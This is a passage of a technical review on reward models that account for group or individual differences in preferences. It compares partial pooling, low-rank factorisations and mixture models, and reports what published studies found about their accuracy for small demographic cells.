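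The registered multilevel model had partially pooled age effects and no interaction term. Its success therefore shows how much shared attribute effects can improve a cell's estimate, but doesn't test the weighting of a cell-specific interaction. Kim later added an interaction between sex and age and a structured prior for age. With 50 respondents, these reduced the error for withheld cells from 11.1 to 9.9 points, but they never reduced the error for sampled cells by as much as one point.

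The synthetic respondents were language models that answered the survey in the role of Korean personas. As a fixed prior, their answers replaced the additive prediction. If the synthetic rate for a cell is p₀ and y of its n real respondents use a service, the estimate is

(y + κp₀)/(n + κ),

so the synthetic rate counts as κ extra respondents. For a withheld cell, y and n are zero and the estimate is p₀, no matter how much data the other cells have. That is why the error stayed at 14.4 points, worse than using the overall average.

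After the main comparison, Kim added the synthetic rates to the multilevel model as a covariate, an extra input whose influence the model estimates from the observed cells. With 50 respondents, this reduced the error for withheld cells from 11.1 points to 8.3 when the synthetic answers came from Google's Gemini, but only to 10.3 when they came from LG's EXAONE. A covariate can help even if the synthetic rates are all too high, as long as they are higher in the cells where the true rates are higher. Because Kim designed this version after seeing the earlier results, it needs a test on new data.

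Reusing the older 2023 survey results unchanged gave an error of 3.7 points, lower than every method based on a small new sample until the sample size reached 800, when the multilevel model did better. The older survey had 9,699 respondents, though, and when Kim drew equally small samples from both years, the multilevel model with current data was more accurate. A developer with a large but slightly dated preference dataset may therefore do better to start from it than to rely on a few new raters.

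The multilevel model's uncertainty estimates were too narrow. Its 95% intervals contained the full survey's rate 86% of the time with 50 respondents and only 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but didn't remove the errors from the model's assumptions. Some of the shortfall may be because the model estimated unweighted rates and Kim scored it against weighted ones, which differed by 2 points on average.

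This evidence covers media use in one country, with two attributes and 14 cells. The overall average missed the cells by 11 to 12 points, so sex and age evidently mattered a great deal. In the Pew surveys, racial groups differ from the population by only about 8 points. Where groups differ less, the overall average is a better guess, and attribute effects can improve on it less.

### Attribute offsets in a reward model

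A reward model can pool its parameters in the same way. If it scores a response with a weighted sum of features φ(x, y), the weights for a cell can be

β(cell) = β₀ + β(women) + β(over 65) + u(women over 65),

where β₀ is a set of weights that everyone shares, the next two terms are offsets for the attributes, and u is an offset for the cell. The features could come from a language model that all groups share. Training then minimises

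Σ −log σ(β(cell) · [φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)]) + λ_A Σ|β(attribute)|² + λ_C Σ|u(cell)|²,

where the first sum is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and the others penalise large offsets. A cell with 20 comparisons can reduce the loss only slightly by changing its offset, so the penalty keeps u near zero. A cell with 20,000 can reduce the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty on u has the same effect as assuming that each of its weights has a standard deviation of τ, with λ_C = 1/(2τ²). For an unseen cell, u stays at zero and the score comes from the shared weights and attribute offsets.

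Partial pooling removes the need to decide when a cell has enough data for a separate model. With 50 weights and interactions worth about 0.4 in score, a separate model becomes more accurate than the additive one at about 1,250 independent comparisons. If the interactions are spread evenly over the weights, partial pooling gives the cell's own data a weight of about N/(N + 1,250), where N is the number of comparisons. At 1,250 comparisons, either model alone would have an error of 0.4, and the partially pooled model would have an error of about 0.28.

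The developer can choose the penalties by testing several values on raters who were not in the training data.

A brief literature search found no hierarchical Bayesian reward model tested on crossed demographic groups. The closest match, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), ranks whole AI models. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each talked with two anonymous chatbots at once and chose the better one. Each AI model has an overall skill, plus partially pooled adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The statistical model learns how widely the adjustments can vary separately for each attribute. A rater's choice depends on the difference in skill between the two AI models and the difference in their summed adjustments.

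Rankings varied most with age. An AI model's rank among the 28 in the study differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places within age groups, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. The method has no interaction term, so the adjustment for a young Black Republican is the sum of the separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues can therefore correct for the make-up of the population using census shares for each attribute separately, whereas a method with interactions would need the size of every combination of attributes. But the method assigns skill only to whole AI models, so it can't score a response it hasn't seen.

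Homan and colleagues included crossed groups in their multilevel model of safety ratings, but they pooled the raters and conversations rather than the interactions. They gave interaction effects a fixed, very wide prior, with a scale large enough to move a 50% rate to 99%. This prior barely pulls small cells towards the additive prediction, which helps explain why their estimates for groups such as the ten Indigenous raters were so uncertain. Learning τ from the data would probably have reduced that uncertainty.

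Partial pooling can also be applied to individuals instead of cells. One benchmark in *Agentic-Priors* (2026) fits a hierarchical model to earlier users' choices. It starts each new user with the population's average tastes and the variation around them, then updates its predictions as that user makes choices.

### Fine-tuning as informal pooling

Many developers already use a rough form of partial pooling when they train a reward model on everyone's data and then fine-tune it on one group's. Fine-tuning starts from the pooled weights and moves towards the weights that best fit the group. If it stops early, the result lies between the two, much as if moving away from the pooled weights had been penalized. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger group also gets more updates, so its model moves further. But the learning rate and the number of passes determine how far the model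 moves, and neither depends on τ or on the number of people who made the comparisons.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured what such fine-tuning gains and costs. They used simulated users from two datasets:

- In PersonalLLM, each of 100 users has a random mix of ten existing reward models' preferences, usually dominated by one. The minority is the 15 users whose preferences the others share least.
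- In DSP, each of 500 users prefers one of five response styles. Three styles with 5% of users each form the minority, while 60% prefer an academic style and 25% a business one.

Each user supplied 20 training comparisons. The base model, built on the open model Qwen3-4B, received every user's ID and some of their past choices. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the minority's comparisons alone.

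The full method, PAFO, adds a step for use when a user's group is unknown. This step trains a single model to match the base model's predictions on majority users' comparisons and the fine-tuned model's predictions on minority users' comparisons, while also fitting the users' recorded choices. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
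|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model without user information | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Base model | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the minority | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| Base model with extra weight on the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Fine-tuning on the minority raised its accuracy by 13 to 16 points and lowered the majority's by 15 to 29. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a failure because they want one model that serves everyone. PAFO avoids the loss for the majority but keeps only about a third of the minority's gain. If a group-conditioned system knows a user's group, it can keep the minority's whole gain by using the fine-tuned model for the minority and the base model for everyone else.

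The differences between the better methods are small. On PersonalLLM, the minority's test set has 300 comparisons, so PAFO's lead over extra weighting is five correct predictions. The gain from fine-tuning is much clearer, at 49 correct predictions.

The simulation also favours fine-tuning. Its groups are defined by what their members prefer, so the minority differs sharply from the majority, and in DSP everyone with the same style chooses by the same rule. Demographic cells overlap far more in their preferences, and their members disagree among themselves, so fine-tuning on a few hundred comparisons from such a cell would offer a smaller gain, and the comparisons would be noisier.

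### When pooling hides a real difference

The main danger of partial pooling is that it pulls an unusual cell towards an average that is wrong for it. Suppose 80% of older women prefer a response, the additive prediction is 50%, and interactions in other cells are typically about 5 points. With 20 respondents and the weights calculated earlier, the estimate for older women averages about 56%, which is 24 points too low. The 95% interval would run from about 47% to 65% and exclude the true rate. The raw rate, despite its sampling error of about 9 points, would be a better estimate.

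This happens because older women are an exception among ordinary cells. If most cells had interactions of 30 points, as in the crossed example, the model would learn a τ of about 30. It would then give the 20 respondents a weight of 90%, and the estimate would average 77%.

Pooling makes a cell's estimate worse on average when its interaction is larger than

√(2τ² + σ²/n).

For 20 respondents and a τ of 5 points, the threshold is about 12 points. If the interactions follow a normal distribution, only about one cell in 80 exceeds it, and pooling improves the estimates for the rest. But a developer can't easily tell which cells exceed it, because among 405 cells with 20 respondents each and a true rate of 50%, about two would show a raw rate of 80% or more by chance.

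A method with a low average error can still be very inaccurate for a particular group. In Kim's study, with 800 respondents, the multilevel model's error averaged 3 points across sampled cells but reached 19.5 points in the worst cell. Mismatched survey weights may explain part of that error, since weighted and unweighted rates differed by as much as 13 points in one case.

A model with a cell offset becomes more accurate as data arrive. In the example, its estimate comes within 5 points of the true rate, on average, at about 420 respondents. A purely additive model never gets that close, however many older women are in its data. Developers can also use different values of τ for different subjects, or a prior that allows for a few large interactions among many small ones, though neither helps much with 20 respondents. They can check more directly by recruiting more people from any cell whose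 raw rate is far from its additive prediction. A fresh sample of 100 is enough to tell a true rate of 80% from one of 50%.

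## Low-rank reward models, which weight a few shared reward functions

Partial pooling makes the estimates for small cells more stable, but a reward model with thousands of features still has to learn thousands of weights for every attribute value. A low-rank reward model needs far fewer, because it assumes that groups differ only in how they weight a few shared reward functions. It learns these functions from everyone's comparisons, so a small group needs only enough comparisons to estimate its own few weights.

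### Shared functions and group weights

The reward for group g is

r_g(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_g.

Here e(x, y) is a language model's embedding of the prompt and response, a list of d numbers. V is a table with d rows and K columns. Each column turns the embedding into one score, so V holds K reward functions that all groups share. The list w_g contains group g's K weights. K, the rank, is much smaller than d.

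Suppose K is 2 and the two functions happen to reward brevity and caution. Response A scores 2 points higher than response B on brevity and 1 point lower on caution. For a group with weights of 0.9 on brevity and 0.1 on caution, the score difference is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, so the model predicts that 85% of the group's members prefer A. For a group with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is −0.4 and the model predicts 40%.

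Training adjusts V and all the groups' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Every comparison helps determine V, but only group g's own comparisons determine w_g. To add a group later, a developer freezes V and fits only the group's K weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression with K inputs.

At the earlier rate of 100 independent comparisons per weight, a new group with eight weights needs 800 comparisons, while a separate model with 50 weights needs 5,000. The number of people still matters. If members of the group vary as much as in the earlier example, 100 people would have to make 11 comparisons each instead of 67, and 30 people would have to make about 160 each instead of 1,000. A group of 25 or fewer still could not reach the same accuracy.

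The learned functions rarely have clear meanings like "brevity". *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the weights can take any value, replacing V with VR and every w_g with R⁻¹w_g, for any invertible K × K matrix R, leaves all predictions unchanged. Only the complete reward direction, Vw_g, has a definite meaning, so a developer can't learn what a group values by reading its weights one at a time.

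### Counting the parameters

Rennard and Xypolopoulos list 1,791 groups with up to three attributes in the Pew surveys. The table shows how many parameters a reward model would need for all of them, assuming embeddings of 4,096 numbers and, in the low-rank models, eight shared reward functions.

| Model | Calculation | Parameters | Prediction for an unseen cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | 1,791 × 4,096 | 7,335,936 | None |
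| Shared weights plus an offset for each attribute value | 32 × 4,096 | 131,072 | Sum of the offsets |
| Low-rank, with separate weights for each group | 4,096 × 8 + 1,791 × 8 | 47,096 | None of its own |
| Low-rank, with weights added up by attribute | 4,096 × 8 + 32 × 8 | 33,024 | Sum of the weights |

At 100 comparisons per parameter, the separate models would need 734 million comparisons, and the low-rank model with separate group weights would need 4.7 million. Penalising large weights would lower both figures, but the ratio between them shows how much data the factorisation saves.

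The last row combines low rank with the additive structure from the earlier sections. The weights for women over 65 are

w(women over 65) = w₀ + w(women) + w(over 65),

where w₀ is a set of weights that everyone shares. The number of parameters then depends on the number of attribute values and not on the number of cells. Crossing all seven Pew attributes would raise the number of cells to 21,600 without adding a single parameter. An unseen cell also gets its own prediction, since each of its attribute values already has weights.

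Low rank and additivity are different assumptions, and preferences can satisfy one without the other. In the crossed example, where most older women and younger men prefer A while most younger women and older men prefer B, a single shared function is enough, with a weight of +1 for older women and younger men and −1 for the other two groups. But no sum of an age weight and a sex weight can produce that pattern.

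Conversely, an additive model always has limited rank. The seven Pew attributes allow at most 25 independent reward functions, one for the baseline and 24 for differences between attribute values, however many cells they form. Additivity alone therefore doesn't justify choosing K = 8. The effects of different attributes must also overlap, as they would if age and religion both affected how much people valued caution.

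### What groups share and what each must learn alone

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove how the error depends on the two kinds of parameter. They consider G people who each make n comparisons, but the mathematics is the same if each "person" is a group whose comparisons are independent. The loss is how much reward someone forgoes because their chatbot was trained on an estimated reward function instead of their true one. Leaving out constants, it is with high probability at most

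√[K log M/(Gn) + (K + log(G/δ))/n],

where M is the number of meaningfully different models that training could produce and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

The first term contains Gn, the total number of comparisons, so it mostly reflects the error from learning the shared functions. The second contains only n and is the error from learning one person's own weights. If the shared functions are linear, as in the factorisation above, log M grows like dK + GK. Substituting this splits the first term into dK²/(Gn) and K²/n, and only the first of these shrinks as more people join.

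Park and colleagues also prove that, for any method, the loss in some cases is at least a constant times √(K/n). Comparisons from other groups can make the shared functions as accurate as a developer likes, but a cell with 20 comparisons must still estimate its K weights from those 20. Adding weights up by attribute avoids this problem but misses the cell's interactions.

The upper bound also assumes that everyone's true reward is a weighted sum of K shared functions, and that people's weights spread fairly evenly over all K directions, which Park and colleagues call diversity. If only a very small group cares about one of the functions, the data contain little information about it and the guarantee no longer applies. This is a serious gap for work on intersections, because very small groups most need help from the shared data.

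Park and colleagues also analyse an alternative that sorts people into C clusters and learns one set of weights for each. More clusters fit people's preferences more closely but are harder to estimate. The bound includes both effects, with one term that measures how far members differ from their cluster and another that grows like KC/n. The guarantee is also weaker, because its estimation terms shrink with the fourth root of the amount of data instead of the square root, so halving them takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. They attribute much of this to the proof, which must allow for every possible assignment of people to clusters, so clustering may work better in practice than the bound implies.

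### A stronger claim about minorities

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies the factorisation to known, non-overlapping groups. The paper compares this approach with the full MaxMin method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains a chatbot to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. SharedRep-RLHF keeps that goal but learns the groups' rewards from shared functions.

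The theory assumes linear rewards and non-negative weights that sum to one. One result also assumes that every prompt has some chance of appearing and that every possible reward model clearly separates the responses to at least one prompt. The last condition can't hold as written, because the permitted models include one that gives every response a score of zero.

According to the central lemma, the error in any group's estimated reward shrinks like √(d/N), where N is the size of the whole dataset. With separate models, N would be the size of the group's own data. Unlike the bound by Park and colleagues, the lemma has no term for what each group must learn alone, so it implies the same accuracy even for a group with no comparisons. That can't be right, because the data would contain no information about how such a group weights the shared functions. The proof factors one error vector out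 of a sum over all the groups, which is valid only if every group has the same error.

Mukherjee and colleagues use this lemma to derive the total number of comparisons needed to bring the worst-off group's reward within ε of the best achievable. One part of the total grows like 1/ε². Another part, the comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group, grows roughly like 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the gap between that group and the nearest other one, measured by how varied the ideal responses for each group are. Halving the gap multiplies this part by about 16. With hundreds of cells, many would be about equally badly off and the gap would be tiny. The result has the same problem as the lemma, but its estimate for this part may also be too pessimistic, because mistaking one group for another that is almost as badly off does little harm.

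The experiments used two simulated groups, a majority and a minority. On film reviews, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was positive and, to a lesser extent, short. On school mathematics problems, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones. The table shows how the chatbot's responses scored by the minority's standard. A chatbot trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

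| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared functions | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared functions helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, as expected if sharing reduces noise but adds some bias. The separate models' mathematics scores also fell and rose again as the minority grew, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of the gaps.

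These experiments don't test the low-rank assumption. The model had two shared functions for reviews and 16 for mathematics, but only two groups. With at least as many functions as groups, each group can have its own reward function, as with separate models. The improvement must therefore come from something else about the training, perhaps from training the same network on both groups' comparisons. A test of the low-rank assumption would need many more groups than functions.

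### Tests on individual users

Three studies come closer to such a test because they fit a few shared reward functions to many people. All three fit the weights to individuals rather than demographic groups, and none reports accuracy for intersecting subgroups.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used the frozen embeddings of an existing reward model and learned only V and each person's weights, which had to be non-negative and sum to one. With 643 people and eight functions, this takes about 38,000 parameters, compared with more than two million for either PAL or VPL (variational preference learning, which infers a vector for each person from their comparisons). The researchers chose K from values between 2 and 50 by testing on held-out data.

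They ran three tests, each with some people for learning the functions and others who arrived later with a few comparisons:

- In PersonalLLM, 1,000 simulated users supplied 45 comparisons each and 1,000 newcomers supplied nine. In the most varied version, LoRe predicted 93.3% of the newcomers' choices, compared with 86.4% for a single reward model trained on everyone.
- For summaries of Reddit posts, 20 paid raters supplied 150 comparisons each and 20 newcomers supplied 50. LoRe scored 66.7% and the single model 64.3%.
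- In PRISM, 643 people and 643 newcomers supplied about four comparisons each. LoRe scored 71.0% for the newcomers, ten points above the single model.

PersonalLLM suits the method unusually well. Each simulated user's reward is defined as a weighted sum of ten reward functions, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the low-rank assumption holds exactly. Each comparison also pairs the user's most and least preferred responses, which leaves out pairs the user likes about equally.

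The PRISM result is more surprising, since four comparisons can reveal little about anyone's tastes, and there is now good reason to doubt it. When Eldagla and colleagues reran LoRe's released code, they found that it formatted chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from its punctuation. When both responses were formatted the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than that of the reward model that supplied the embeddings. LoRe's developers confirmed privately that the fault had affected their published figures, but the size of the error is unclear because the 98% is not one of them.

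Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. They trained all of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model, rather than keeping the embeddings frozen, so that its last layer produced the shared scores. The training data were about 61,000 response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Simulated raters judged the responses by 13 measurable features, such as length and the number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each feature.

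The researchers tested the model on 500 new simulated users. With 32 shared functions and ten comparisons from each user, it predicted about 70% of their choices. Refitting the last layer of a model trained without information about who made each choice did no better than ignoring the differences between users. This suggests that the shared functions have to be learned from data that record who made each choice, although the refitting may also have failed because the last layer has far more weights to fit from ten comparisons. The 2024 language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when shown the same ten examples.

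In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated users, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. They held out each in turn and adapted to it with 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. They had kept only comparisons on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test shows how well the method can work when disagreement is common, but doesn't measure how common disagreement is.

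The most direct evidence from real people comes from Eldagla and colleagues. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each person's weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the person's own departure from it. Training penalises large values of both. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population, so the change in accuracy shows exactly how much the personal part contributes.

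The personal weights did not measurably improve accuracy. For 200 raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the full model was 3.0 points more accurate than the existing reward model that supplied its embeddings, but removing the personal weights changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This held without the penalty on personal weights, and also for the raters who had made at least 250 comparisons. Among 1,029 people in PRISM, a person's own reward direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other person's.

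They also learned the shared functions from 140 of the Community Alignment raters and adapted the model to the remaining 60. A model with only the shared weights predicted 66.6% of these 60 raters' choices. Adding personal weights lowered this to 65.4% with five comparisons from each rater, and to 66.1% with 50.

| Study and data | Users | People in training | New people | Comparisons per new person | Accuracy of one model for everyone | Accuracy with fitted weights |
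|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | Simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| LoRe, Reddit | Real | 20 | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| LoRe, PRISM | Real | 643 | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reward features, UltraFeedback | Simulated | Varied | 500 | 10 | Lower | About 70% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition, Community Alignment | Real | 140 | 60 | 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The LoRe rows show the figures published before the correction. In the other rows, all the clear gains come from simulated users whose preferences follow a known formula.

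Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could find personal preferences at all by altering PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of people had opposite preferences along one direction. The method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, even with only 15 comparisons per person. The method would therefore have detected any large, opposed preferences of this kind in the real data, at least if the embeddings represented them.

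Smaller differences might not have shown up. The study trained on about 60% of each rater's comparisons, or 135 for the typical Community Alignment rater. Estimating eight weights from 135 comparisons gives an error of about 2√(8/135), or 0.49 in score, which is 12 percentage points near an even split. In the Pew surveys, racial groups differed from the population by only about 8 points on average. A difference of that size could be undetectable in each person's data but clear in the pooled comparisons of several hundred people. The study also scored predictions of individual choices. A better test for group-conditioned models would fit weights to attribute values instead of individuals and score predictions of each group's shares.

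### How a small group's preferences drop out

A low-rank model can represent only K reward functions, so training keeps the ones that improve the overall fit most. Suppose the model already represents what everyone has in common and has room for one more function. Two groups depart from the common preferences in unrelated ways. One contains 30% of people and departs by 1 in score, and the other contains 1% and departs by 3. To a first approximation, a function's contribution to the fit is the group's share multiplied by the square of its departure:

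- For the larger group, it is 0.30 × 1² = 0.30.
- For the smaller group, it is 0.01 × 3² = 0.09.

Training therefore uses the remaining function for the larger group. On a prompt where everyone else is evenly split, 95% of the smaller group may prefer one response, but the model still predicts 50% for them. The contrast is even greater with the actual Bradley-Terry loss, which falls on average by 0.033 if the model represents the larger group's departure and by only 0.005 if it represents the smaller group's. A large departure helps a small group less than the squared departures would imply, because once a choice is nearly unanimous, departing further hardly changes the choice probabilities.

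Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change this, since it leaves both groups' shares as they were. Nor does fitting the small group's weights afterwards. Those weights can only recombine functions that the model has already learned, so the error remains even if the group then supplies thousands of comparisons. Adding the penalised cell offset from partial pooling, u_g, to the low-rank reward would remove this limit:

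r_g(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ(V w_g + u_g).

A low-rank model can still represent a small cell well if preferences are close to additive, as they seem to be in surveys. Older Hindu women, for example, would then differ from the average by roughly the sum of the differences for women, older people and Hindus, so the model can represent them well as long as it keeps the reward functions that capture those differences. It represents a cell poorly if the cell has large interactions of its own, or if it belongs to a broader group, such as a small religion, whose own function was dropped.

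### More functions, different weights and the choice of K

Raising K makes room for the small group's function but requires more parameters and more data. In the example with 1,791 groups, each extra function adds 5,887 parameters. Each group then has one more weight to estimate, so doubling K from 8 to 16 doubles the comparisons each cell needs from 800 to 1,600. The extra functions can also fit noise in the data instead of the small group's preferences. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many functions the model may in effect become a collection of separate reward models, one for each rater.

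Reweighting the data changes which reward functions training keeps. If both groups in the example counted equally, the smaller group's departure would contribute nine times as much as the larger group's. LoRe already weights individuals equally, because its objective averages the loss within each person before summing across people. Reward Basis Decomposition pools all comparisons, so people who made more of them count more.

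Giving every cell equal weight is riskier, because small cells look more unusual than they are. With 50 features, a cell that matches the average but has only 100 comparisons will appear to differ from it by about 2√(50/100), or 1.4 in score, which is more than the 30% group in the example truly differs. Training could then use its few functions to fit the quirks of the particular people who represent the smallest cells. A compromise is to give small groups more weight than their share but less than equal weight, and to check the result on people outside the training data.

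Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, as LoRe and SharedRep-RLHF do, makes small groups more likely to be modelled poorly. If one group likes what another dislikes, a model with signed weights can represent both with one function, weighted +1 for one group and −1 for the other, while a model with non-negative weights needs a second function that is the negative of the first. Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 simulated people who had opposing tastes. With one shared function, signed weights were 89% accurate and LoRe was 51% accurate, which is close to chance. LoRe reached 89% with two functions.

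The restriction also limits how extreme a group's rewards can be, since an average of the shared functions must stay within their range. It also doesn't suit additive weights for unseen cells, because the sum of the weights for women and for people over 65 may contain negative numbers or fail to add up to one. Developers could convert the sum into valid weights, but then the effects on the reward would no longer be additive.

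The studies don't establish a best value of K. In Barreto and colleagues' simulations, models with at least 32 functions performed best on varied preferences, although only 13 features determined the choices. In the simulation by Eldagla and colleagues, accuracy stopped improving at four functions, although the simulated tastes involved ten concepts, many of which overlapped in the embeddings. On data from real people in Community Alignment, their model did about equally well with one to 20 functions, as one would expect if it was learning only what people had in common.

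Developers usually choose K by its average accuracy on held-out data, which is a poor guide for small groups. Recovering the lost function in the example would raise accuracy for the small group from 50% to 95%, but overall accuracy by only 0.45 points. In the Community Alignment experiments, results varied by about 0.4 points between training runs, so a developer could easily mistake the gain for noise and choose the smaller K. Comparing held-out loss separately for each group would reveal the gain, provided the small group has enough held-out raters.

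## Mixture models, which sort people into a few preference types

A low-rank model gives each group its own blend of a few shared reward functions. A mixture model instead assumes that there are a few types of people, each with its own reward function, and that demographic cells differ mainly in their proportions of each type. A small cell's data is then needed only to estimate those proportions.

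### A cell as a set of proportions

With K types, the probability that a member of cell g prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, g) = Σₖ πₖ(g) σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)),

where rₖ is type k's reward function and πₖ(g) is the share of the cell that belongs to type k. Suppose 90% of type 1 and 20% of type 2 prefer response A. If 70% of women over 65 belong to type 1, the model predicts that 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69% of them prefer A. If only 25% of men under 30 belong to type 1, it predicts 37.5% for them.

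The model has to learn K reward functions, plus K − 1 shares for each cell, since the last share is whatever remains. Community Alignment has 48 cells, one for each combination of age, gender and ethnicity. With 50 weights per reward function, four types need 200 weights and 144 shares. The total is 344 numbers, compared with 2,400 for separate models and 500 for an additive one. At the earlier rate of 100 comparisons per weight, four equally common types need about 20,000 comparisons, instead of 240,000 for separate models, provided that the model can identify each rater's type.

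The accuracy of the estimated shares still depends on the number of people in the cell. If 30 women over 65 have supplied comparisons and the model has placed each one correctly, their estimated share of type 1 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The two types differ by 70 points on the prompt above, so the predicted preference has a standard error of about 0.7 × 8, or 6 points. The raw rate among the same 30 women would have a standard error of about 8 points and would cover only that prompt, while the estimated shares apply to every prompt, including those that nobody in the cell has judged.

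These savings depend on the strong assumption that an older woman of type 1 chooses just as a young man of type 1 does. For an unseen cell, the developer also has to predict the share of each type, for instance with a regression that adds up the effects of each attribute. Such a regression brings back the additive assumption, this time about the proportions of types.

### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

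If developers knew each type's reward function, they could infer a rater's type from that person's choices. If they knew everyone's type, they could train the reward functions in the ordinary way. At the start they know neither. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, alternates between the two problems:

1. Choose K and start with K different reward models.
2. In the expectation step, multiply together the probabilities that model k gives to each of a rater's recorded choices. The product, Lₖ, measures how well type k explains that rater.
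3. In the maximisation step, retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the raters it explains best.
4. Repeat both steps until the assignments settle.

Standard EM divides each rater among the types. The probability that a rater belongs to type k is

γₖ = ρₖLₖ / Σⱼ ρⱼLⱼ,

where ρₖ is the share of all raters who belong to type k. Suppose someone has made ten comparisons, and model 1 gives each choice a probability of 0.7 while model 2 gives each 0.5. The products are 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028 and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001, a ratio of about 29 to 1. If the types are equally common, the rater counts as 97% type 1 and 3% type 2 in the next round of training.

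MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) uses a simpler version called hard assignment. It assigns each rater entirely to the type with the largest Lₖ, regardless of the types' sizes. It then uses the resulting reward models for max-min training.

They tested the clustering on 60 of their simulated raters, split evenly between two contrasting groups, and set K to 2. After four rounds, the algorithm had placed all 60 correctly on each of three datasets. This shows that EM can recover types when they are distinct, equally common and known in number, none of which is guaranteed with real raters.

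### How many answers place one person

Suppose two equally common types choose A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on pairs that separate them, and with the same probability as each other on all other pairs. Each answer to a separating pair multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of one type or the other, so three answers favouring the same type give odds of 4³, or 64 to 1. If only 30% of pairs separate the types, a rater needs about ten comparisons to see three of them.

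Ten comparisons is a favourable case, because a type 1 rater gives three consistent answers only 51% of the time (0.8³). Otherwise some answers cancel, and more are needed. On average, one type gets three answers ahead after about five separating pairs, or 16 comparisons.

The number of comparisons needed rises steeply when the types are less distinct. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each answer changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and reaching at least 64 to 1 takes about 180 comparisons on average. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67. These figures assume that the developer already knows both reward functions, but EM has to estimate them from the same answers.

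Standard EM can estimate the share of each type in a cell by averaging the members' type probabilities, so it doesn't need to place every member with this much confidence. It still needs several answers per person, because with only one answer each, a mix of people with opposed preferences looks the same as a group of undecided people.

### PAL, in which a person is a blend

*PAL*, also from 2024, doesn't put anyone wholly in one type. It borrows the idea of an ideal point from psychology: people prefer whichever response lies closer to a point that represents their taste. PAL learns K prototype points and places each person at

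a = Σₖ wₖpₖ,

where pₖ is a prototype and the weights wₖ are non-negative and sum to one. A neural network transforms the responses and the ideal points so that distances between them match people's choices. As with the low-rank models, adding a new user means fitting only that person's weights.

In a second version of PAL, the prototypes change with the prompt, and a person's reward is the weighted sum of the prototypes' rewards. That makes it a low-rank reward model with restricted weights. It averages scores, whereas a true mixture averages choice probabilities. Suppose two types have score differences of +3 and −3 on a pair of responses, and a cell is 70% type 1 and 30% type 2. A mixture predicts that 68% of the cell prefer the first response. Blending the scores in the same proportions gives a difference of 1.2, which predicts 77%. The mixture is right if the cell contains two opposed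 groups, but the blend is right if each member has mixed tastes.

PAL did well on data with built-in types. In one test, each synthetic user had one interest, such as art or mathematics, from a set of two to six, and said whether they agreed with statements about those interests. Accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the true number of interests, but the test used 10,000 users per interest and up to 1,000 answers per user. Another test added colour filters to pairs of generated images to create two groups with opposite tastes. PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

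In the simulations, several prototypes predicted worse than one when there were too few answers per user. Predicting a new user's preferences also required more answers from that user as K grew.

### Small or negative gains with real raters

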